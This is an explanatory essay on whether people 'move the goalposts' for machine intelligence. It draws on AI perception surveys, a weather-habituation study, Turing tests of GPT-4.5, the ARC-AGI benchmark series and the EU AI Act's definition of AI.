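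To find out whether people credit machines with more or less than they used to, researchers need to ask the same questions in different years. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) compares its first wave with two more in 2023, with 3,500 American participants in total. People rated AI higher on four mental faculties in 2023 than in 2021, and the 2021 ratings were already higher than the researchers had predicted.

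The share of people who believed some AI was already sentient did not change significantly between 2023 (about 19 per cent) and late 2024 (17 per cent), according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. Each survey had about a thousand respondents, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. In 2024, another 38 per cent weren't sure whether any AI was sentient. The researchers ran another survey in 2025, so the series will soon cover five years.

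Ladak and colleagues cite an AIMS result that 10 per cent of respondents thought ChatGPT was sentient, while about twice as many thought that at least some existing AI was. "AI" can bring to mind a film robot or a secret laboratory project, whereas ChatGPT is a product that people can try. A rising score for AI in general may therefore reflect what people imagine as well as what they have seen.

In the largest study of change over time, *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked roughly a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like", from May 2023 to August 2024, with a few months missing. They collected 11,790 usable answers. The most common metaphors were a tool, a brain and a search engine. Over time, more people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine.

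Cheng and colleagues measured how human these metaphors were with a language model that estimates how likely a word is to fill a gap in a sentence. For "AI is a teacher", they compared "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with "It is a teacher". The metaphor counts as humanlike if "he" or "she" is more likely than "it". They measured warmth and competence with another program, which represents each text as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each metaphor's score depends on how close its list is to the lists for words such as those for kindness or ability, compared with the lists for their opposites.

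The table gives the changes in both series.

| Study | What it measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Ratings of AI on four mental faculties | 2021 to 2023 | Rose |
| AIMS | Belief that some AI is already sentient | 2021 to 2024 | No clear change; 17% at the end |
| Cheng and colleagues | Share of metaphors that are humanlike | May 2023 to August 2024 | Rose 34% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Warmth of metaphors | May 2023 to August 2024 | Rose 41% |
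| Cheng and colleagues | Competence of metaphors | May 2023 to August 2024 | Fell 8% |

The fall in competence scores is the only result here that resembles the AI effect, but it probably isn't an example of it. Three of the four metaphors with the highest competence scores were computer, synthesizer and search engine, and all three became less common. Someone who switches from "a powerful computer" to "a wise friend" lowers the average score without necessarily thinking that AI has become less able. Humanlike metaphors can also be unflattering. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time and doesn't understand the context.

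Another problem is that Cheng and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. The sample closely matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. But when Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to both a Prolific sample and their usual one, the two samples' answers differed significantly on 82 per cent of the items. For example, 11 per cent of the Prolific participants thought that sentient AI exists, against 17 per cent of the others. Adjusting for demographic differences didn't reliably remove such gaps. This matters less for the trend than for the level at any one time, as long as Prolific attracted the same sort of people throughout.

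More familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people see less mind in it, though Weizenbaum might have expected it to. In Colombatto and Fleming's study, people who knew AI better attributed more consciousness to language models. Pauketat and colleagues likewise found that people who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it. The Prolific participants saw less mind in AI on average despite being more exposed to it, so something else about them must have outweighed the exposure. Ladak and colleagues also mention an experiment in which participants rated ChatGPT higher on planning and feeling after seeing three of its replies. But Weizenbaum did not have in mind the kind of explanation people get from using a chatbot or reading about one.

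On balance, people credited AI with somewhat more mind in 2023 than in 2021, and described it in warmer and more human terms in 2024 than in 2023. These findings are compatible with the AI effect because the machines were changing too. ChatGPT appeared between the first two waves of AIMS, so people in 2021 and 2023 had very different systems in mind. Measuring the AI effect would require asking people every year about an ability that machines already had at the start, such as playing chess or reading handwriting.

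### How many years unusual weather stays remarkable

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measures how long Americans keep remarking on temperatures that used to be rare. This let the climate researchers estimate the speed of renormalization, or how fast people get used to a change, without a survey. Their method is the most promising model for estimating that speed in the case of AI.

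The researchers began with 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. A program marked a tweet as about the weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and they checked 6,000 tweets by hand. They then counted the weather tweets for each county and week.

Next they needed a fixed standard for what is unusual. For each county and each week of the year, they took the average temperature in 1981–1990. The difference between this average and the actual temperature is the anomaly. They then estimated how the number of weather tweets depends on this year's anomaly and on the anomalies in the same week of earlier years, going back 15 years. In a simplified form, the equation is

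log W = β₀A₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + β₁₅A₁₅ + controls

W is the number of weather tweets, A₀ is this year's anomaly, and A₅, for example, is the anomaly five years earlier. The controls allow for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users. They also allow for lasting differences between counties, the usual seasons in each state, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

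If people get used to the weather, β₀ will be positive and some of the later coefficients negative. Suppose that β₀ is 0.04 per degree of unusual cold, that β₂, β₃, β₄ and β₅ are each −0.01, and that the rest are zero. The first unusually cold year raises the number of weather tweets by about 4 per cent per degree. If the cold returns every year, the coefficients that apply add up to zero by the fifth year after the first, and people tweet about the weather no more than they would in a normal year.

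The real estimates follow this pattern. In the coldest quarter of the data, weeks 3°C colder than the old average stopped attracting extra comment once a county had experienced them for more than about five years in a row. The effect faded even faster in hot, humid weather, though Moore and colleagues had less data on this and their estimate is less precise.

From the same coefficients they worked out what people now treat as normal:

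B = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈, where wₖ = βₖ / (β₂ + β₃ + … + β₈)

B is the temperature that people expect, and Tₖ is the temperature k years ago. The baseline therefore comes from the weather of two to eight years ago, with years two to four counting most. Under a projection with high greenhouse gas emissions, the twenty-first century would seem almost ordinary against this baseline. The country would get much hotter, but in an average of 26 per cent of years it would be cooler than people expected.

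People might stop mentioning the cold because they have bought better coats. To test this, Moore and colleagues used word-scoring programs to measure the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. People had stopped remarking on the weather, but extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

The tweets cover less than three years, so the study could not follow the same people for a decade. The estimate comes from comparing places and seasons that had warmed or cooled by different amounts in the past. This assumes that one county's reaction after several unusually cold winters shows how another county would react after the same number. News coverage may also have influenced what people tweeted about, although media organisations posted less than 5 per cent of a sample of the tweets.

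### What the same method would need for AI

To measure this speed for AI, researchers would need a capability that arrived on a clear date, but most have several possible dates. For speech recognition, they could choose the first dictation programs, Siri in 2011 or Microsoft's test result in 2016, and the estimated speed would depend on the choice. The capability should also stay the same. Three degrees of cold are the same every winter, but a translation program may improve every few months, and each improvement can surprise people again.

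Researchers would also need to compare groups that got the same feature at different times. If a company releases a feature to everyone on the same day, researchers can't separate the effect of three years' exposure from everything else that happened in those three years. Companies often release features in one language or country before another. If English speakers had an automatic captioning tool two years before Polish speakers, researchers could compare what each group wrote about it in the same month.

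The hardest part of tracking perceptions is measuring them consistently over time. Counting posts about captioning measures how often people mention it, but someone can stop mentioning a tool she still considers intelligent. To study whether people stop calling a tool intelligent, researchers would have to find what share of the posts discussing it credit it with intelligence. A simple word count would be misleading, since "intelligence" also appears in "artificial intelligence" and "smart" in "smartphone". It would be better to remove the dates, shuffle posts from different years and have people rate them all by the same instructions.

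Any new product loses its novelty, even one that nobody thought intelligent, so researchers could compare the captioning tool with a non-AI product released at the same time, such as wireless earphones. Suppose that 20 per cent of posts about each express surprise at first, and that three years later the share is 5 per cent for captioning and 10 per cent for earphones. Surprise at captioning has fallen to a quarter of its original level, but ordinary loss of novelty would have halved it, so only the remaining halving could be peculiar to AI.

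Moore and colleagues' second measure, which showed whether the harm from weather had faded along with the remarks about it, would also be worth copying. For software that refuses card payments or filters job applications, researchers could compare how often people mention the software with how often it turns somebody down. If mentions fell while refusals didn't, people would have got used to something that still affected them just as much.

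The five-year figure doesn't transfer directly to AI. The third week of January comes once a year, whereas a driver may use route planning twice a day. People also expect the weather to vary around a normal level, but they have no such level for machines.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". The search found over 8,000, and the researchers paid three people to rate each one for its relevance to AI and for optimism or pessimism about AI's future. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

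They also looked for the subjects most closely associated with AI in each period. Their selection includes the following:

| Period | Subjects associated with AI |
|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | Speech, voice, automation, space weapons |
| 1990–1994 | Handwriting, translation, maps, science fiction |
| 1995–1999 | Chess, computer games, Mars |
| 2000–2004 | Drones, vacuum cleaners, military vehicles |
| 2005–2009 | Voice recognition systems, search engines, GPS |
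| 2010–2015 | Driverless vehicles, computer vision, empathy |

These lists are only samples, so they don't establish a timetable of the AI effect, although handwriting, chess and search engines each seem to be associated with AI for about five years and then replaced by something harder. Fast and Horvitz point out that some subjects, such as computer games, remained strongly associated with AI after their first appearance. Voice recognition came back after fifteen years. Chess appears in the period when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and it may have dropped out later because newspapers write less about any match once it is over.

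Neither Fast and Horvitz nor Cheng and colleagues estimated how many years a task takes to lose the AI label. Fast and Horvitz measured optimism rather than surprise, and Cheng and colleagues' series covers only 16 months. The newspaper data could supply a rough answer. In Fast and Horvitz's hypothetical example, the keyword "space" appears 80 times in all articles and 25 times in articles about AI, a share of 31 per cent. Researchers could calculate this share each year for articles on machine translation or navigation software, including those that never mention AI. If the share fell while AI coverage as a whole was growing, that would be good evidence that journalists were dropping the label, and the rate of the fall would show how fast.

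## Tests and definitions of intelligence since language models

Newspaper archives can show when journalists stopped linking a task with AI, but written tests and definitions are more useful for judging whether they were right to stop. These have dates and authors, so we can compare what people said would count as intelligence with what they said after a machine met their criteria. Language models have met several such criteria in the past few years, and in the disputes that followed, each side has accused the other of changing the criteria.

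### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator in his test would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He never set a pass mark, but some contest organisers later treated this prediction as one and passed a program if it fooled 30 per cent of the judges. A stricter standard requires interrogators to do no better than chance.

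Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run three Turing tests of language models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), members of the public chatted online with one partner at a time. With the most successful instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent for people. Jones and Bergen called this a pass because interrogators did about as well as they would have by guessing, although real people were still judged human more often.

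Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, removed the ambiguity by returning to Turing's arrangement, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the person. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people through Prolific. Each participant played eight five-minute rounds by text message, four of them as the interrogator, and Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

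Some of the language models were given only some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and didn't pretend to know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system over the real person.

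| System | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human far more often than the actual humans did. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators weren't just guessing. The 30 per cent threshold means little, since GPT-4.5 would have passed it without the persona, and ELIZA would have come within three points of it among the Prolific participants.

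It is less clear what GPT-4.5 demonstrated. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only about 12 per cent. One of the reasons that most often led them to a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. The persona therefore helped GPT-4.5 partly by hiding what it could do. Turing had partly foreseen this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified.

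Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. They suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the hardest part of being human to imitate, because computers have become so good at logic and numbers. This resembles Santoro and Monin's finding that people who read about AI put more weight on love and humour. But the interrogators were trying to win a game by spotting the computer. They could know that asking for a difficult sum is a poor way to do that and still think that arithmetic takes intelligence.

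The result did not settle whether machines are intelligent, even among people who took it seriously. Some critics objected that the judges were gullible amateurs. That was a good objection to Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that fooled about a third of the judges at a 2014 contest in London. It is weaker here, because judges who can't tell the difference would pick the machine about half the time, and these judges picked GPT-4.5 about three-quarters of the time. GPT-4.5 must have matched their idea of a person more closely than real people did. Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did not consistently do better, though the researchers didn't specially recruit experts.

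Other critics said that passing the Turing test had never been proof of intelligence, and philosophers had made this objection decades before any machine passed. Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that the test might be too easy because human judges are fallible. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next line. He argued that this machine would pass without having any intelligence.

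### The dispute over human-level intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026), an invited comment in *Nature*, answers yes. Its four writers, who include a philosopher, a linguist and a data scientist, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't think there is an exact threshold. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that we recognise clear cases without one, as when we say that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

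Some people who believe that machines have human-level intelligence now use three levels of evidence instead of a single test, as Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that the best language models have reached the first two levels and that hardly any humans reach the third.

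Their main complaint is that language models are held to a higher standard than people. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence based on their conversation and work, without looking inside their heads, and on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. They answer critics who say that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories, and those who say that models lack bodies by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They also reject the objection that a model acts only when a user asks it to, arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only ever answered questions.

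Several philosophers were unconvinced. In a comment on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argued that the double standard is justified. We know that a person's answers come from a human brain, and that is evidence about how she produced them. If a shopper learns that a market is full of wax fruit, she is right to stop judging the fruit by its appearance. When asked whether good enough results could persuade him that a machine was intelligent, Maudlin said that results alone never could, and gave the look-up table as his reason. His position is consistent, and he isn't retreating from a behavioural test, because he never accepted one. But he still needs to explain what a machine's inner workings would have to be like for it to be intelligent, since otherwise no discovery could count in its favour.

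Daniel Story found a problem with the four writers' definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do. Tasks that involve controlling a body seem to fit that definition. The writers dismiss the demand for such tasks as a bias in favour of humans, but their own definition makes humans the standard.

It is also unclear whether the standard is one person or all of humanity. No single person can do almost everything that humans can do. A surgeon, for example, usually can't also compose an opera and prove theorems. The models look very strong if they only have to match one person's breadth, but one serious gap might disqualify them if they have to match what people can do between them. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing. Someone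 could easily accept that a model has general intelligence and still deny that it is AGI.

Other critics say that it is the optimists who have changed the definition. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*, hold that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. In their view people later weakened the term, first to mean good scores on benchmarks or the ability to do economically useful work. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence formally as

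Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent π can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. Unlike Hernández-Orallo's formula, which uses a set of tasks M, this one gives engineers no list of tasks to prepare for. It is not a practical test, though, because there is no general way to compute K.

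This definition supports part of the reply. A model that does well only on familiar kinds of exam would score badly, since most of the sum comes from other tasks. But Legg and Hutter's formula measures only results, not how the agent obtains them, so Block's look-up table would get full marks wherever its stored answers worked. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, citing pigeons that learn to pick out photographs with people in them. They may be right, but a requirement about process isn't part of the original definition that they accuse others of abandoning.

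Their best evidence is an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. Language models often reached the same verdicts as people, but gave confident answers where people held back because the evidence was thin or contradictory. This difference in behaviour matters to anyone who relies on the answers. They also object to economic definitions of AGI, yet they count the small number of firms with meaningful returns from AI as a reason to doubt that AGI has arrived. Johnson reports that Chen and his co-authors also dislike economic standards, but for the opposite reason. They think the industry demands perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person.

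Intelligence has never had a single agreed definition, so both sides in this exchange can cite an older one that suits them. Each side's accusation that the other changed the standard is therefore hard to prove in general. It is easier to check in cases where someone wrote down a test, published the scores and then replaced the test.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet's ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has had two such replacements. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet released the benchmark in 2019 with his theory that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Every puzzle was different so that memorizing old ones wouldn't help.

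The winner of the first public ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report that a new competition with more than a million dollars in prizes raised the best score from 33 to 55.5 per cent, still short of the 85 per cent target. They called ARC-AGI the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. Within weeks, OpenAI's model o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power.

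ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up to run the competitions, released a harder version in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says the 2024 results showed a need for a more challenging version to keep driving progress. The format stayed the same, but the puzzles needed several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds to solve one, up from 30. By the end of that year, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle.

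The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games instead of grid puzzles. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, gives two reasons for the change. The games would test abilities that the grids had left out, such as exploring and choosing goals. The designers also suspected that companies had, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one test, a version of Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of the colours, although neither the benchmark nor the numbering was mentioned in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from having seen them.

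| Version | Released | Best score around release | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 100.00% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. For the third version, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for AI, and the technical paper later gave 0.50 per cent for the best model. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished it, so the human figure doesn't mean that an ordinary person gets everything right.

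The AI figure depends heavily on the scoring rule. For each level that a machine completes, its score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient human player. There is a cap, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a game of five levels. Suppose that a machine completes the first two levels and then gets stuck. If it was as efficient as the human player, it gets 3/15, or 20 per cent. If it needed three times as many actions, it gets a ninth of that, about 2 per cent. A score below 1 per cent is still very poor, but a machine can get one while making some progress.

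OpenAI and ARC Prize then disagreed over the test conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. According to The Decoder, this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI used its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarized older material when space ran out. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

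Under the technical paper's rules, official scores would use no harness. Its reasoning was that a real AGI wouldn't need outside help with a particular task. It had good evidence for excluding harnesses designed around the games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. OpenAI's settings weren't specific to the games, and they kept the model's recent reasoning available to it, much as people remember what they were just thinking. By September ARC Prize had decided to publish results from both kinds of setup.

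The choice of harness made a great difference to the score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score as 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning. The general results list GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, so they evidently use the second harness, at least for this model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Under the same conditions as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score, so the headline overstates the harness's role.

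ARC Prize had expected that even when machines solved a game, they would need many more actions than people. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize reported its failed prediction along with the result, as we would expect if it meant the test seriously.

### When a new test is a fair replacement

Once all systems score close to 100 per cent on a test, it is no longer useful for comparing them, and that is an ordinary reason to write a harder one. Doing so moves the goalposts only if people also stop giving the old result the meaning they had promised to give it, as if a school set a harder paper and then told last year's pupils that their marks no longer counted.

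ARC Prize mostly passes this test. It announced early, in January 2025, that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap between humans and AI towards zero (ARC Prize, 2025). The technical paper calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". After Astra's result, the foundation said that Astra had cleared the bar and made meaningful progress towards generalization, but that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The foundation treats success as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and it still counted the result in Astra's favour.

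It also said it had made clear at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, but the launch announcement contains no such warning. Anyone who read only "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%" could reasonably have expected closing the gap to mean more than it did.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version in the series is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for tasks that machines fail will see low scores at every launch, however capable machines have become in general. A low first score is therefore weak evidence about how far AI is from human ability overall. A set of tasks chosen to be easy for AI and hard for humans would be equally unrepresentative.

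How long each gap lasts is more informative. Models took about five years to approach 85 per cent on the first version. On the second, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2 per cent by June 2026, fifteen months after the test's release. The gap on the third lasted less than six months under the more generous conditions. These periods aren't strictly comparable, because the tests and cost limits differ, and companies have a stronger reason to work on a famous benchmark than on an obscure one. But if the next gap also closes within months, it will be harder to argue that machines lack some general ability that the tests repeatedly fail to measure.

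According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of technology news, work on a fourth version had already begun and a fifth was planned when the third launched. It also reports ARC Prize's view that the field can declare AGI when there are no more gaps to test. This criterion is awkward because someone who fails to find a gap may not have looked hard enough, and the people who look also decide when to stop. After Astra, the foundation said that it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Few humans would do well at either, so if the foundation tests them, it will no longer be using tasks that are easy for ordinary people.

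### Definitions with money attached

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is quite demanding, because it excludes systems that only answer questions, however well, and systems that merely equal human workers. It is also vague about who should measure "most" work and whether physical jobs count.

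In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed on a different definition in 2023. Under their contract, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than the share of all work, but it is a strange proxy for intelligence, because a narrow program that sold advertising could earn that much and a brilliant system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

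OpenAI's obligations to share its technology with Microsoft were due to change once it reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. This gave the companies a reason to define AGI with a figure, since the term's meaning could otherwise be disputed for years.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement again on 28 October 2025. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an independent panel of experts must now verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer decide the matter alone, and it had less to gain from an early announcement. But the panel still needs a definition of AGI, and its members could disagree about one, as the writers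 in *Nature* did.

The website Metaculus, where people forecast the answers to precisely worded questions, took a different approach. In 2020 it asked when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system would have to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots
- score at least 90 per cent on a set of puzzles about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to
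- do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play

A harder question from the same year requires a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari from its instructions. Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations fall far short of that Turing test.

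Both questions were still open in July 2026. Metaculus hasn't made its criteria harder after each success, but they have become difficult to apply. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4 easily beat the required SAT score in 2023, but outsiders can't check how many past papers were in its training data. Companies also have little reason to spend 100 hours on an old video game to settle a forecasting question. Years could therefore pass between a machine gaining the abilities a question was meant to detect and anyone showing that it met every condition. Fixed criteria let us check whether people have kept to their original standard, but that standard may still measure the wrong things.

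### How to judge an accusation of goalpost-moving

To judge whether someone has moved the goalposts, we first need to know who stated the old criterion and whether they did so before the result. People can only move a goalpost they set or accepted, so one critic isn't bound by another's forecast. We also have to check that the machine met the criterion as written, under the agreed conditions. If it did, we can ask whether the new criterion measures a different ability or only demands more of the same one. Switching to a different ability needs a reason that would have been just as good before the machine succeeded. It also helps to know who gains from the change. Having something to gain doesn't prove bad faith, but the explanations of those who do need the most careful checking.

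GPT-4.5 passed a strict version of the test Turing proposed, though only for five minutes and only with a persona. Some people then said that the Turing test doesn't measure intelligence. Anyone who had publicly accepted the test and dropped it in 2025 without giving a reason could be accused of changing their mind to avoid concluding that GPT-4.5 is intelligent. The accusation doesn't fit Jones and Bergen, who had already mentioned the test's known limitations as a measure of intelligence in 2023, when GPT-4 was still falling short of humans. It also doesn't fit critics who follow Gunderson or Block.

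ARC Prize wrote both the old criterion and the new one. The third version measures something different, since a player now has to explore and discover the goal, and this would have been worth testing even if o3 had failed. The foundation has an interest in finding new gaps, because an unbeaten benchmark attracts attention and prize money. But it reported Astra's success promptly and kept the older scores on its website. Its clearest change to a stated rule was to publish scores from a second harness, which helped the machines. The series is a fair replacement for saturated tests, though its launch slogan was overstated.

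The claims about AGI at Astra's release are weaker. TNW reports that ARC Prize did not accept the conclusion OpenAI drew from the result, and quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI's own criterion, set in 2018, was about economically valuable work, and a score on unfamiliar video games can't show that a system outperforms people at most jobs. OpenAI also has a great deal to gain from being the first company to reach AGI, even if the 2025 contract reduced the direct reward for saying so. If it rests the claim on ARC-AGI-3, it has replaced a demanding criterion with one its model had just met. That moves the goalposts closer to the machine, which needs the same justification as moving them away.

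## What laws and official registers count as AI

Legal definitions of AI determine which systems companies have to test and document and which ones governments have to list. If lawmakers stop counting an old technique as AI, as Hofstadter's wording of the AI effect would predict, a program that uses it can still refuse people loans or benefits without appearing in any official count.

### The European definition

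The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system may keep learning after its release, but it doesn't have to. The Act's preamble says that the ability to infer separates AI from "simpler traditional software" and from programs that only carry out rules written by people.

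The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, reads the definition. A system can infer by learning from data or by reasoning from facts and rules that experts have supplied. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

| Counts as AI | Doesn't count as AI |
|---|---|
| Spam filters trained on labelled emails | Databases and ordinary spreadsheets |
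| Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions | Sales dashboards that make no recommendations |
| Early expert systems for medical diagnosis | A chess program that uses minimax search and set rules for judging positions |
| Language models | Physics-based weather forecasts that machine learning speeds up |

A minimax program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, assumes that each player will choose their best move, and scores the positions it reaches. The Commission leaves such programs out because they apply predefined rules and don't need to learn from data. Deep Blue would probably fall outside the definition too, although the Commission doesn't mention it. But the Commission's list of AI techniques includes "search and optimisation methods", so a lawyer could argue either way. Hawley names Deep Blue as an example of "classic AI".

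The Commission's reason for excluding the chess program would apply equally to a program written yesterday, so the exclusion isn't necessarily an example of the AI effect. The Commission comes much closer to the effect when it suggests recognising "basic data processing", which isn't AI, by checking whether a system has been "used in consolidated manner for many years". Under this test, familiarity alone counts against calling a system AI, whatever the system can do. But the Commission treats long use only as an indication, and it applies the idea inconsistently, since MYCIN, which dates from the 1970s, would still count as AI.

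The same passage also excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression is a common way to calculate credit scores. It estimates the probability p that a borrower will default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x's are facts about the borrower, such as the number of missed payments. A computer chooses the weights b to fit the records of past borrowers. It is unclear whether the Commission meant to exclude regression itself or only software that makes it faster. Excluding regression itself would contradict the Commission's own example of fraud-detection systems, which also learn from labelled records.

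Lawyers noticed such problems as soon as the Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, five months before it formally adopted them. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, found no obvious logic behind the examples, though it expected many readers to welcome the exclusion of regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published a critique titled *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines give medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, then mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" a few pages later.

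The confusion may not matter much in practice. Conventus Law's *EU*, an article by lawyers at Linklaters, argues that the Act's main duties apply to a few sensitive uses, and that the technology they need will often clearly be AI. That is plausible for a language model that ranks job applicants, but less so for credit scoring, which a short formula can do. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

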